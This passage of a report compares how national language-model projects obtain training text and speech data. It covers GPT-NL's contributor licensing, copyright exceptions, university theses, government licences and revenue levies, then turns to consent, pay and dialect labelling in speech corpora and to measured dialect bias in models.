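This arrangement is also why GPT-NL's parameters, or weights, are not freely available. To keep its promise to contributors, TNO distributes them under a controlled licence, so that it knows who has the model and can tell users about changes, for example after a contributor leaves. A developer that lets anyone download its weights does not know who has them and cannot recall old copies. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that customers will get the weights on request, at prices meant to recover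 running costs, as the conditions of the subsidy require.

TNO has not released GPT-NL to the general public. In February 2026 it began trials with five users, including Gem, a chatbot that almost 30 municipalities use to answer residents' questions, and HIP, a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters. TNO planned a wider roll-out to researchers and paying customers in the second half of the year. The latest item on its project page, dated 10 November, is about a newsroom trial at DPG Media, one of the publishers that contributed articles, and there is no release announcement on the page.

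### Using the web unless owners object: Switzerland

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive gives developers another way to use protected text, through two exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material). Article 3 lets research institutions mine anything they can lawfully read, provided the purpose is scientific research. Owners cannot forbid this. Article 4 lets anyone mine such material for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the owner has reserved the right in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice on a website. GPT-NL falls under Article 4 because it will have commercial customers.

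The Swiss team that built Apertus relies on this exception and honours opt-outs, even when a site opted out after a crawler had copied it. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the team set out to comply with EU copyright rules. Owners are not paid and need to act only if they object. The team also trained the first version with a method that leaves some words out of the learning signal, to make the model less likely to memorise long passages.

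Keller cites Apertus as proof that a project can respect owners' refusals and still use the web. The small version of Apertus scores higher than GPT-NL on four Dutch tests, although he concedes that the models differ in too many ways for this to be a controlled experiment. HPLT alone, a European web collection, contains over 150 billion Dutch tokens, which GPT-NL's rules bar it from using.

However, developers must find refusals to honour them, and the law does not prescribe a format. Van Oort and colleagues found no crawling tool that could recognise every kind of machine-readable opt-out with an acceptable error rate, which is one reason they did not use the general web. A robots.txt file is easy to check, but a program that reads only robots.txt would miss a refusal written in a publisher's terms of use. The EU's code of practice for AI developers commits signatories to respect robots.txt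 and to identify other suitable signals. Boek9's *Consultatie EC over protocollen rechtenvoorbehoud op tekst-datamining onder AI-wet en GPAI-gedragscode* describes a European Commission process to agree on those other signals.

Courts have also not settled whether training counts as text and data mining. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI, whose model had reproduced song lyrics. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that the text and data mining exception does not cover memorisation. This first-instance ruling was open to appeal and concerned text the model could repeat, so it would not necessarily apply to a model that learns from a text without storing it. If higher courts decided that training needs prior permission, Apertus would have to defend its use of trillions of tokens, and GPT-NL very few. This is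 the best argument for the Dutch approach, and Keller leaves it out when he counts what GPT-NL gave up.

### Theses that nobody could license

A request to the Dutch universities showed how much these two approaches differ in practice. SURF asked the university libraries for material from their online repositories, which hold student theses, doctoral dissertations and journal articles. The copyright working group of UKB, the libraries' consortium, concluded that the universities could not agree because they did not own the texts (UKB, 2026).

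Students own the copyright in their theses. As far as the working group knew, no student had ever opted out of text mining, so under Article 4 a developer could arguably have used every thesis on the open web. The group refused to treat this as consent, because no university had told its students that they could opt out or had a procedure for handling requests. The group concluded that the use of old theses could not be approved retroactively, ethically or legally, and that the universities or the GPT-NL team would have to ask each former student for permission.

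Dissertations were even harder because many authors had later signed their rights over to publishers. Publishers also hold the rights to journal articles that Dutch authors may share under a special provision of copyright law, and the working group ruled out using these articles in the future as well.

New theses are a different matter, because a university can put the question to students when they submit. The working group sketched several ways to do it:

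- The university keeps theses on its internal network, where outside developers cannot reach them.
- It publishes them with a notice that AI training requires the student's permission, and blocks scraping.
- It makes permission for training a condition of publication, so that students who refuse keep their theses offline.
- It publishes all theses and lets each student choose, which the group expected to be difficult in practice.

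Each of these requires a new licence form and a procedure for refusals. For dissertations, the doctoral regulations would also need to change, and the university must ask for permission before the author signs with a publisher. A university that adds a question to its submission form can get a clear answer for every new thesis. For older theses, it would have to trace thousands of former students.

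In 2025 the libraries' directors declared that they had no objection to GPT-NL using articles under CC0 and CC-BY. The working group also urged them to withdraw the declaration for CC-BY. That licence requires anyone who reuses a work to credit the author and note any changes, but a chatbot's answer usually blends many sources without naming them.

The GPT-NL team excludes ShareAlike text because it assumes that a model is an altered version of its sources. On that assumption, the CC-BY duty to give credit would apply to the model too. This is a difficulty for the project, whose public corpus contains 48 billion English tokens from a collection of open scientific publications. The project publishes information about each dataset, and CC-BY allows credit in any reasonable manner, so a public list of sources may be enough, though no court has settled the point.

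One member of the working group wondered if the discussion was pointless, given that foreign companies had scraped the internet long ago. The others replied that someone else's copying is no justification. They also said it would be downright hypocritical for GPT-NL to drop its published principles and scrape the repositories as others had.

### Legal deposit and collective agreements: Norway

Norway's National Library has a fuller collection of the country's publications than almost any developer could assemble. A 1989 act requires publishers to deposit copies of their work with the library, which has been digitising its collection for about two decades. The library has a record of who published each item and when, which is most of what a provenance record requires. But holding these copies does not by itself give the library permission to train models on them, because the act is meant to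 preserve publications as source material for research and documentation, and depositing a book does not transfer its copyright.

The library therefore needs agreements with rights holders, and it already has one with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. The library pays Kopinor a fee to show books still in copyright on its website to readers in Norway. Nordic law allows such agreements to cover authors who do not belong to the organisation that signed, an arrangement called extended collective licensing. Authors who object can withdraw their works.

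For AI, the Norwegian government first wanted to know how useful the protected material was. The library and two universities trained Norwegian models with and without copyrighted books and newspapers, partly to inform a scheme for compensating authors. In the Netherlands, by contrast, contributors agreed on a percentage before anyone knew how useful their text was.

### Text the state already owns: Taiwan and South Korea

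A government can avoid most negotiations by starting with its own documents. Taiwan's AI Training Corpus, run by the digital ministry, collects text from public bodies for AI developers. Taiwan already had a standard licence for government data, which permits commercial reuse with credit and is compatible with CC-BY, so developers don't have to check separate terms for each agency.

South Korea has a similar system with more options. The Korea Open Government License has long had four types. Type 1 requires only credit, Type 2 also forbids commercial use, Type 3 forbids altered versions, and Type 4 forbids both. A company that wants to sell a model can train it on Type 1 text but not on Type 2 or Type 4 text. Whether it can use Type 3 text depends on whether a model is an altered version of its sources, the question that troubled the Dutch team. In early 2026 the culture ministry moved to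 add a type meant for AI training, so that agencies and developers would not have to guess.

An agency can license only what it owns. A ministry's website may contain a consultant's report, a press photograph or a letter from a citizen, and someone has to identify these before applying the standard licence. They must also decide what to do about people named in the documents, as with the Slovak court rulings. Official text is also a very good source of regulatory language but a poor source of everyday speech.

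### Contributions from institutions, and a corpus for Meta

Countries without large digital archives have sought text from other organisations. Ukraine's digital ministry is developing a national model with the mobile operator Kyivstar and has asked public bodies, universities, publishers and media for text. Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre coordinates, collects material through agreements with universities, libraries and other institutions across Latin America, and had gathered about eight terabytes by 2025.

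Calls for contributions bring in archives that crawlers cannot reach, and the institutions that send the files can describe them. But an institution that holds a text often lacks the right to license it, as the case of the Dutch university libraries (UKB) shows, and an eager contributor may not check as carefully as UKB did. A project that accepts a donated archive should ask who owns the rights to each part of it.

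Both projects also build on foreign models (Ukraine on Google's Gemma, Latam-GPT on Meta's Llama), so even perfect records of the contributions would cover only a small part of all the text used to train them.

Estonia went further and agreed in early 2025 to let Meta train Llama models on the country's language collections. Most Estonians will use foreign models whatever their government builds, so supplying good text may do more for Estonian in everyday use than a small national model would. But the government cannot make Meta retrain a model if an Estonian author later objects, and it has little say over how much weight Meta gives Estonian.

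### A private corpus that does much of the work

The French company Pleias showed with Common Corpus that a large corpus can be built without a state. Common Corpus contains about two trillion tokens in roughly 50 collections, all out of copyright or under open licences. Pleias accepts ShareAlike text, so the corpus includes Wikipedia. Like the Dutch team, Pleias avoids text when the only basis for using it is that the owner has not objected.

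In the Dutch project, the collections that van Oort and colleagues took from Common Corpus add up to about nine-tenths of their public corpus, nearly all of it English, German or code. Common Corpus holds only about 8 billion tokens of Dutch, mostly from books and papers around 140 years old. State backing seems to add most in the national language, where collecting text requires archives, courts and publishers to cooperate.

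### The routes side by side

Sizes refer to different parts of each corpus and are not directly comparable.

| Project and size | Right to use the text | Who receives money | Are the texts public? | If an owner objects later | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, GPT-NL: 36.4bn Dutch tokens public, about 25bn licensed | Open licence or contract | Contributors share half of net licence revenue | Open part yes; licensed part only as descriptions | Blocked output, or payment until the next version | Trials; no general release |
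| Switzerland, Apertus: 15tn tokens in the first version | Text and data mining exception | Nobody | Mostly drawn from public collections | Team removes the site's pages before later training | Open model since September 2025 |
| Norway, National Library | Legal deposit plus agreements | Rights holders, where an agreement covers them | Only the free part | Authors can withdraw from collective agreements | Library trains Norwegian models |
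| Taiwan, AI Training Corpus | Standard government licence | Nobody | Yes | Agency can stop publishing; old copies remain | Corpus in use |
| South Korea, public licence types | Standard government licence | Nobody | Yes, on the terms of each type | Agency can stop publishing; old copies remain | Licence type for AI training added to the original four |
| Ukraine | Contributions from institutions | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the agreement | Building on Google's Gemma |
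| Latam-GPT: about 8 terabytes | Agreements with institutions | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the agreement | First model presented February 2026 |
| Estonia | Government offers existing collections to Meta | Nobody | Partly | No recall from a trained model | Offer made in 2025 |
| Common Corpus (private): about 2tn tokens | Public domain and open licences | Nobody | Yes | Publisher can drop the text; old copies remain | Published |

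### Does a share of revenue pay anyone?

GPT-NL stands out in the table because it promises half of its revenue to the people who supplied text. Keller argues in the Open Future analysis that this promise may be worth very little. He doubts that the model will sell, because it does poorly in Dutch on the published tests compared with older and smaller models.

GPT-NL would have to sell very well to cover much of the news publishers' costs. An adviser to NDP Nieuwsmedia told Vels that its members spend €400 million a year on journalists' salaries. If GPT-NL earned €5 million a year in net licence revenue, a good result for a project with a budget of €13.5 million, contributors would share €2.5 million. Even if all of that went to the news publishers, it would cover about 0.6% of those salaries. Because contributors share net revenue, even a popular model could leave them little if TNO sets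 prices to recover running costs and deducts those costs before dividing the money.

The GPT-NL team responded to such doubts in general terms in September 2026, telling Privacy First that GPT-NL is not meant to compete with the largest international models. The team sees its strength in specialised uses for organisations that want control over their data and systems. Smit had said much the same in 2025, when he aimed for roughly the level of GPT-3.5 and expected large customers to close the gap by training the model further on their own tasks.

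That argument defends the model reasonably well, but the payment scheme less well. Organisations with secret files may accept a worse model that runs on their own servers, and some will pay for it. But they can also run open models such as Apertus on their own servers, without a licence fee. The first customers were the interior ministry, which paid for three of the five initial trials, and two project partners, TNO and the Forensic Institute, which ran the others. *Motie van de leden El Boujdaini en Kathmann* (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026), a motion from June 2026, asked parliament to urge the government to become a launching customer. If the state is the main buyer, the publishers' share comes out of the public budget, and the ministry could have paid publishers a fixed fee at the start, with less risk to them.

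Keller also objects that contracts reach only owners who are organised enough to negotiate. The publishers have an association, but freelance journalists whose articles are in the publishers' archives take no part in the negotiations, and the Dutch authors' union has noted that it is unclear whether and how these writers will be paid. The people those journalists interviewed have no claim under the agreement. Norway's extended collective licences are a partial remedy because they can cover authors who belong to no organisation, though an author still has to come forward or be found to receive money.

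### A levy instead of a licence

Keller proposes a levy on the revenue of every commercial service that uses a model trained on publicly available information. Developers could train on such text without asking permission, and a right to payment that rights holders could not sign away would replace the right to opt out under Article 4. The money would go to rights holders and to public-interest media, libraries, archives and open projects, whose material developers use even though nobody can sell a licence for it.

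He points out that GPT-NL has already built most of the machinery. Contributors share a fund, divided based on use, and payments begin when the model earns money. But a contract cannot make other companies join, and those with the largest revenues have the least reason to volunteer. His case is strong as a way of raising money, because even a small percentage of the whole market's revenue would almost certainly exceed half of GPT-NL's income.

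In December 2025 a committee under India's industry ministry made a similar proposal. It recommended a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Owners could not refuse, and a single body would collect royalties based on the developers' revenue. Nasscom, the software industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception with opt-outs, close to the European rule. India's plan would pay the owners of works, while Keller would also support institutions that keep text available without owning it.

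Owners have opposed levies so far, and they have a point, because some object to the use itself, however much they are paid. A royalty would not protect the Roma who fear that a model fluent in Romani would help the police eavesdrop. Nor would it protect a newspaper that doesn't want a chatbot to answer questions with its reporting, although under Keller's proposal owners would keep exclusive rights when a service consults an article after training to answer a question.

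A levy would also change the reasons for keeping records. Developers would no longer need to document that an owner had agreed, which is the part of provenance that GPT-NL pays most for. If the fund paid by use, someone would still have to know whose text went into each model, including models whose makers disclose little. A fund that paid by a simpler measure, such as a newspaper's circulation, would need no training records and be easier to run, but it would be less fair to the authors whose work the models used most.

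## How do speech projects obtain consent and record dialect?

The Dutch university libraries would have had to trace thousands of former students to license their old theses. Speech projects seldom have this problem, because languages with little written text usually have few usable recordings either. Builders have to make new recordings, so they can ask speakers directly for consent and about their dialect.

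Speech collections are small by the standards of language models. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that India's Project Vaani, the largest collection discussed here, has 31,255 hours of speech, of which people have transcribed 2,043. At roughly 8,000 words an hour, the transcripts contain about 16 million words, less than half of what the Dutch team recovered from Creative Commons websites. Such collections are useful mainly for building systems that turn speech into text and for testing how well models handle the way people talk.

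### One recording, from recruitment to release

The Indian government's Bhashini language programme and private donors fund IndicVoices, a collection of speech in the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of the collection process. Suppose the speaker is a woman in Bihar who speaks Maithili and cannot read.

A participant who can't read first hears about the project from a mobiliser, a well-connected local person who tells her what the recordings are for and what she will earn. A coordinator then meets her in a rented room or at her home. Coordinators are typically young graduates who speak the language, and about half are women, so that female participants feel comfortable. The coordinator explains the purpose, time and pay again and asks her to sign a consent form. Her consent depends on what the coordinator says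 aloud, which an audio recording would document but her signature does not.

The coordinator helps her fill in a registration form with her name, phone number, age, occupation, education, location and language skills. Because she said she speaks Maithili but doesn't read it, the app asks her to describe a typical day, name five cities or complain to a food delivery company, instead of reading sentences aloud. She may skip anything that makes her uncomfortable. She uses her own phone, so that the collection includes recordings from cheap microphones. The team needs 20 minutes of usable speech, which takes one to four hours to record, and pays her half a day's local wage.

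Reviewers then check her identity against the form. Early in the project they heard voices that didn't match the stated age or gender, relatives who had finished a session for someone else, and one person speaking under several names. Some people seemed to have given false details deliberately to meet the project's age and gender quotas. Participants now record a short video. Only women on the review team watch it, and the team deletes it after the check. Women who don't want to be filmed can have a live call with a female reviewer instead.

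Transcribers write down the speaker's words twice, once as pronounced and once in standard spelling. If a Hindi speaker says *humae gaon me* ("in our village"), the first version keeps that wording and the second has *humare gaon me*. A recogniser trained only on the second version would learn to correct dialect as it transcribes, so keeping both lets later developers choose whether to preserve dialect or standardise it.

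The project publishes the recording without her name or phone number under CC BY 4.0, so companies may use it too.

### What speakers agree to

*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) is a questionnaire for people who document speech collections. Speakers often give consent with a single signature, but the questionnaire has separate questions on whether they consented to the collection and use of their recordings, whether they consented to the release of details about themselves, and whether they can revoke consent later, entirely or for certain uses.

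The most important part of a speaker's consent is the stated purpose. For *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a Nigerian collection, more than 250 people agreed to the use of their recordings in speech translation research. That consent would not cover a bank that wanted to train a voice assistant on the recordings. Broader wording, such as "to develop AI", would cover the bank but tell speakers less about what they were agreeing to. The British National Corpus had the same problem with its 1991 form.

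African Next Voices, a programme largely funded by the Gates Foundation, has published its methods for Kenya and South Africa. In Kenya, contributors to *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) had to read the terms and consent before they could create a profile in the app. Many were uneasy about giving their ID and phone numbers, which the team needed only to pay them. In South Africa, speakers for *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) signed contracts and passed ID and face checks to prevent fraud. Paying contributors therefore means holding the identity records that worry them. The South African team encrypts these records and stores them apart from the audio.

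Keeping a link between speakers and their recordings also makes withdrawal possible. Speakers in *Saar-Voice* (2026), a corpus of a German dialect from Saarbrücken, signed a form and learned that they could withdraw at any time. But the team recorded no identifying details and linked the audio only to random speaker numbers. Unless speakers know their number, or someone recognises their voice, the team probably could not find the right files.

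Publication limits withdrawal further. A project can delete its own copy of a recording and leave it out of the next version, but a CC BY licence is irrevocable, so people who have already downloaded the recording may keep using and sharing it. Removing a voice from a model trained on it is harder still. An honest consent form would say that speakers can withdraw fully until the release date and only partly after it.

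### Pay, and whose speech it brings in

The Kenyan project paid speakers 2,000 shillings, about $16, per validated hour of audio. In its pilot, an hour of raw audio held about 350 read sentences, while a validated hour needed 800 to 1,000. On those figures, a speaker records for two to three hours to earn $16, or about $6 an hour. NaijaS2ST paid $15 for about 250 sentences. If its sentences were as long as the Kenyan ones, which averaged six seconds, it paid about $36 per hour of audio, more than twice the Kenyan rate of $16.

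When projects pay only for accepted recordings, speakers bear the risk of not being paid. In Kenya, reviewers rejected between 6% and 17% of spontaneous recordings, depending on the language, nearly always because of poor sound. Someone with a cheap phone in a crowded house is more likely to go unpaid, and the app didn't work reliably on older budget phones. The team wanted each of five age groups to supply at least 15% of contributors, but people over 40 make up about 5%, and 64% of contributors have been to college or university. Ages are missing for nearly 40% of contributors, mostly from the read recordings, so even a project that starts from scratch can end up with incomplete records.

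Vaani had a similar result with a different design. Its specification called for an even spread of ages from 20 to 70, but 61% of its speakers are between 20 and 30. Older people often keep dialect features that younger ones have dropped, so this skew toward younger speakers matters more for recording dialect than for most other uses.

### Projects that rely on volunteers

Common Voice, which the Firefox developer Mozilla started in 2017, does not pay contributors, so it does not need their ID numbers. Anyone can read sentences aloud and check other people's recordings on its website. Speakers release their recordings under CC0, giving up all rights, and people who download the data promise not to try to identify them.

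How much recorded speech a language has depends on whether someone organises its speakers. Wanzare and colleagues report over 1,183 validated hours of Kinyarwanda, while Marivate and colleagues report nine hours, from 28 speakers, for six South African languages combined.

The Welsh national corpus, CorCenCC, is the nearest successor to the British National Corpus. It opened in 2020 with over 11 million words, nearly three million of them from speech. Volunteers could record their own conversations with a phone app designed to collect consent from everyone taking part, whereas the British National Corpus form had room for only one signature.

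Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, ran a competition in 2018 in which groups recorded as many Māori sentences as they could. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech. Many trusted Te Hiku because it had broadcast in their language for decades. A university or ministry new to the community can't easily match that trust.

| Project | Speakers and amount | Places and languages | Payment | Licence |
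|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicVoices (2024) | 16,237 speakers, 7,348 hours | 145 Indian districts, 22 languages | Half a day's local wage | CC BY 4.0 |
| Project Vaani | 158,441 speakers, 31,255 hours | 165 Indian districts, 105 languages | Rate not published | CC BY 4.0 |
| Common Voice | Volunteers; over 30,000 hours | Online, over 120 languages | None | CC0 |
| CorCenCC | Volunteers; nearly 3 million spoken words | Wales, Welsh | None | CC BY-SA |
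| African Next Voices, Kenya | 4,677 speakers, 3,005 hours | Five languages | About $16 per validated hour | CC BY 4.0, by request form |
| African Next Voices, South Africa | 2,353 speakers, about 3,000 hours | Seven languages | Varies by language | CC BY 4.0 |
| Te Hiku Media (2018) | About 2,500 speakers, 310 hours | New Zealand, Māori | Prizes | Kaitiakitanga licence |

IndicVoices has since grown to about 23,700 hours and 51,000 speakers, according to Pulikodan and colleagues.

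### Licences that give a community a say

A speaker can consent to the use of her own voice, but not on behalf of everyone else who speaks the language. According to Digital Watch's workshop summary, *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, Kenyan lawyer Melissa Omino argues for community ownership as well as individual consent. She distinguishes the language community, which has kept a language alive, from the data community, which builds datasets from it.

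The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance meant them to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet every FAIR criterion without benefiting the community it came from. CARE has no legal force, so communities have written licences to put it into practice.

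Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence is named after the Māori word for guardianship, and Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Users must ask for access, which Te Hiku grants to those who will respect Māori values and return benefits to Māori people. In the licence text, Te Hiku argues that by simply open sourcing its data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

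Omino and the legal scholar Chijioke Okorie designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, whose terms depend on where the user is. Developers in Africa and other developing countries get easier conditions, while users elsewhere must share benefits. Maseno University applied it to Dholuo datasets in 2025, according to *NOODL*, a project page from CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Maseno also led the Kenyan part of African Next Voices, which published 723 hours of Dholuo under CC BY 4.0, so the university has released recordings of the same language on quite different terms.

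*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Esethu licence, created by the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners. The licence allows free research use and free commercial use by African organisations. Other companies pay a fee, which must fund more recordings in the same language. The first dataset under the licence contains about ten hours of isiXhosa read by eight people.

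They project that the fees could expand those ten hours to 893 within a year, but their stated assumptions don't support this. Monthly revenue starts at 1% of the original dataset's cost and grows by 20% each quarter, which adds up to about 16% of that cost over twelve months. At the original price, this would buy fewer than two more hours. A larger dataset might earn more, but reaching 893 hours would require far cheaper recording or other funding.

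### Open release or community control

Marivate and colleagues chose CC BY 4.0 for their 3,000 hours of South African speech, but explained in the same paper why they were not satisfied with it. They chose an open licence because researchers in poorer countries often cannot get restricted datasets, a standard licence gives users legal certainty, and nobody has to run an office to answer requests. Another argument for openness is that speakers benefit sooner if every phone maker can use the recordings. The Estonian government could make the same argument for its offer to Meta.

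Their doubts are about who gains. *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) gives the example of a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company that receive the same dataset on the same terms. The company already has the computers, staff and customers, so it can bring a product to the local market before any local firm, which then has nobody left to sell to. On this view, some friction in sharing is useful because it gives local developers time.

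Te Hiku's experience weakens the case for control in one respect. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recogniser, released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio, more than four times what the 2018 competition had produced. A community licence covers only the licensed recordings, and a large company may find enough audio in the language elsewhere. Such licences are also hard to enforce, because outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model which recordings its developers used.

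Corpora can also be legally impossible to combine even when each is open. Van Gassen (2026) analyses this problem for African languages in *Open but Incompatible*. For example, a developer could not merge a ShareAlike corpus with one that charges foreign companies and publish the result under either licence.

But a restrictive community licence can make more data available when a team would otherwise release nothing. Rajab and colleagues describe a project in Namibia that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations and did not release them, because no existing licence would have benefited the people who made them.

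The dispute depends mostly on whether someone in the community can build with the data. Te Hiku has its own engineers and Māori recogniser, so control is clearly useful to it. Where there is no local developer, the recordings go unused if nobody pays the fee. So far the new licences cover very little speech. Tarkowski describes NOODL as a single licence applied to a single dataset. Mozilla, which releases everything in Common Voice under CC0, supported NOODL's development, so at least one prominent advocate of open data thinks the alternative is worth testing.

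As a compromise, both African Next Voices teams publish under CC BY 4.0 with a statement against misuse such as surveillance (Kenya) or voice cloning (South Africa). CC BY 4.0 doesn't permit extra restrictions on people who receive the data, so these statements are probably closer to requests than binding terms, although privacy law still applies. The Kenyan data request form is more useful because the team at least learns who has the files.

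### How projects label dialect

Most catalogues identify a language by its ISO 639-3 code, a three-letter code from an international standard. The Kenyan project uses *luo* for Dholuo and *mas* for Maasai. The standard covers languages but not dialects, and projects sometimes classify varieties differently. The Kenyan team treats Samburu as a variety of Maasai, while ISO gives it a separate code, *saq*. The team also labels its Kalenjin recordings *kln*, a code for a whole group of languages, although the two varieties it recorded, Kipsigis and Nandi, have their own codes.

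BCP 47, the web standard for language tags, lets a tag specify a country, script or registered variety. For example, *hi-Latn* means Hindi in Latin letters and *en-scouse* means the English of Liverpool. Software handles these tags well, but the register includes few dialects. Glottolog, a catalogue that linguists maintain, gives codes to dialects and language families as well as languages, and cites the publications that describe them. It is the best of these systems for dialect, though a fieldworker may still not know which code fits a particular speaker.

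Speech projects can ask where people have lived instead of assigning each speaker a dialect. The place names remain valid if linguists later redraw a dialect boundary. Vaani records every place a speaker has lived since birth and for how many years, and the isiXhosa project asks for birthplace and where the speaker grew up. Vaani also chose its speakers by district instead of by language. It recorded at least 800 people in most districts, none for more than 15 minutes, and encouraged them to speak as they do at home with their families.

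Common Voice lets speakers describe their accent in their own words. This respects the names people use for their own speech, but the answers are hard to group, and many people leave the field empty.

Vaani also asks reviewers from each district, "Does it sound like somebody from your district?" This catches impostors, but it may also raise doubts about a woman who married into the district or a man who returned after twenty years in Mumbai. If applied strictly, the test would make each district sound more uniform than it is.

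### Where labels fail

People who speak several languages often use two in one sentence. Kenyan transcribers mark each switch, but each recording still has only one language label. In one South African example, a Zulu speaker read an English prompt partly in Zulu, saying *ekhombisa* for "which shows". The recogniser transcribed the Zulu word correctly, but the test counted it as a mistake because the reference text was in English.

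Researchers usually measure speech recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. In a dialect without a standard spelling, two careful transcribers can spell the same word differently, and a system's word counts as an error if its spelling differs from the transcript's. IndicVoices' double transcripts reduce this problem. Vaani shows people pictures instead of written prompts, which also works for languages that are rarely written.

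The names that speech projects use for languages and dialects can be disputed or inconsistent. Vaani lists both Rajasthani and Marwari, although many linguists count Marwari as a form of Rajasthani. It also lists both Thadou and Kuki, from northeast India, where some Thadou groups reject the name Kuki and others accept it. A project that merges the two labels takes a side in a bitter conflict. In one paper, the Kenyan team planned for five Kikuyu dialects but reported four, some under different names.

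Precise location labels make speakers easier to identify. Vaani publishes the state, district, postcode, gender and residence history that go with each recording. This is fairly safe for Hindi, which has 14,868 hours of audio from 153 districts. But Paniya, a language of southern India, has only about four minutes from one district, possibly all from one speaker. Anyone from that speaker's village could probably name them. Of Vaani's 105 languages, 26 have less than an hour of audio. For these languages, a project could publish only the speaker's state and give researchers the other details on request.

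### How language filters drop dialect

Labels are useful only if the text survives cleaning before training. Developers run their text through a language identifier, a program that estimates how likely each passage is to be in each language, and discard passages that score too low. These programs learn mostly from standard written text. A sentence in a dialect from the Dutch-German border might score 0.55 for Dutch and 0.35 for German, so a cut-off of 0.65 would remove it.

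The GPT-NL team guards against this by setting a separate cut-off for each collection. To choose each cut-off, van Oort and colleagues run a sample through the filters and score it for five languages (Dutch, English, German, Frisian and Danish) and on 11 other measures, such as repeated lines. Staff then read examples from each score range.

This works well for a collection written largely in dialect, because the reviewers will see that the low scores are not errors. It helps less when dialect is scattered through standard text. If a newspaper archive of a million articles contains a few hundred interviews with people like the ferryman, the sample will probably miss them, and the cut-off that suits the rest of the archive will remove them.

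A more accurate language identifier can cause a corpus to lose regional-language text. The team's web collection, C5, kept only pages that its identifier assigned to one of eight languages, including Dutch and West Frisian. The identifier recognises Limburgish, spoken in the south of the Netherlands, as a separate language, so a page in good Limburgish would be correctly labelled and then left out. The Dutch state recognises Limburgish and Low Saxon as regional languages. Whether the national model's training data includes their speakers' writing may depend on a list of language codes that somebody chose for convenience.

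### What dialect labels have made measurable

Labels let researchers calculate error rates for each group of speakers and find differences that an average hides. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested speech recognisers from five large American companies and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognisers have improved greatly since, but more recent collections show that their accuracy still depends heavily on the kind of speech in the training data.

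Marivate and colleagues trained one speech recogniser on their own recordings and another on an older South African corpus of read sentences. The table gives each recogniser's word error rates on both datasets.

| Training data | Tested on new recordings | Tested on older read speech |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings, mostly spontaneous | 24% | 29% |
| Older read speech | 71% | 14% |

A developer who tested only on read sentences would have preferred the older corpus, and a recogniser trained on it would have failed on ordinary speech. This comparison reflects speaking style and recording conditions more than dialect, but dialect features are also more common in spontaneous speech.

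Pulikodan and colleagues trained separate Hindi recognisers on Vaani speech from nine Indian states and found that each tended to do better in nearby states than in distant ones. The training speech ranged from 130 hours for Bihar to 4.5 for Andhra Pradesh, so the models can't be fairly compared with one another, but the effect of distance still appears when each model's results are compared across states. The researchers could not have found this pattern in a collection labelled only "Hindi". *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) provides a Hindi test set with 1,062 speakers from 102 districts, transcribed by people from the same districts. With about ten speakers per district, it can reveal differences between regions but not reliably between neighbouring districts.

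A language model can understand a dialect and still treat its speakers unfairly, as Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They adapted an older method from social psychology in which listeners judge the same message in two accents. They gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English ("I be so happy") and one in standard American English ("I am so happy"), and asked about the writer without mentioning race. The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. When asked to judge a defendant from only a short text, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard American English. For a murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard American English.

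Those models, up to GPT-4, are now old, but Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found similar prejudice against speakers of German dialects in newer models in 2025. Unlike the older models, these were more prejudiced when told that someone spoke a dialect than when shown text in that dialect. A dialect label that helps a developer find gaps in a corpus could therefore do harm if software passed it to a model along with a job application.

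More dialect text may not make a model less prejudiced against dialect speakers. In Hofmann's tests, larger models processed African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. A national project that collects thousands of hours of dialect may well end up with a model that processes the dialect accurately but is still prejudiced against its speakers, so the project has to test for both accuracy and prejudice.

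## What do data cards and other documentation standards record?

Speech projects collect speakers' consent forms, home towns and dialect names, but a developer who later downloads the recordings sees only what the builders published with them. Since 2018, researchers and companies have proposed several standard formats for this information, and the EU and California now require developers to publish some of it. Most formats describe a dataset as a whole, but a few corpora also attach a record to each document or recording.

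Records for individual items matter when the items in a dataset have different terms of use. If 180 of 200 speakers agreed to any use of their voices and 20 agreed only to research, a description of the dataset can report both numbers, but a company that wants to leave out the 20 has to know which recordings are theirs.

Suppose an archive in Friesland interviews a retired dairy farmer, aged 74, from a village near Drachten. She speaks Wood Frisian, the variety spoken in the east of the province. She signs a form that lets the archive use the interview for speech recognition research and publish it without her name, and that allows her to withdraw later. A volunteer transcribes the interview in standard Frisian spelling, and a program translates the transcript into Dutch. The archive publishes everything under CC BY, and a national project adds the Dutch translation to its training corpus.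 The licence permits commercial use, which the farmer never agreed to, and whether anyone notices depends on what the archive recorded and where.

### Five ways to describe a dataset

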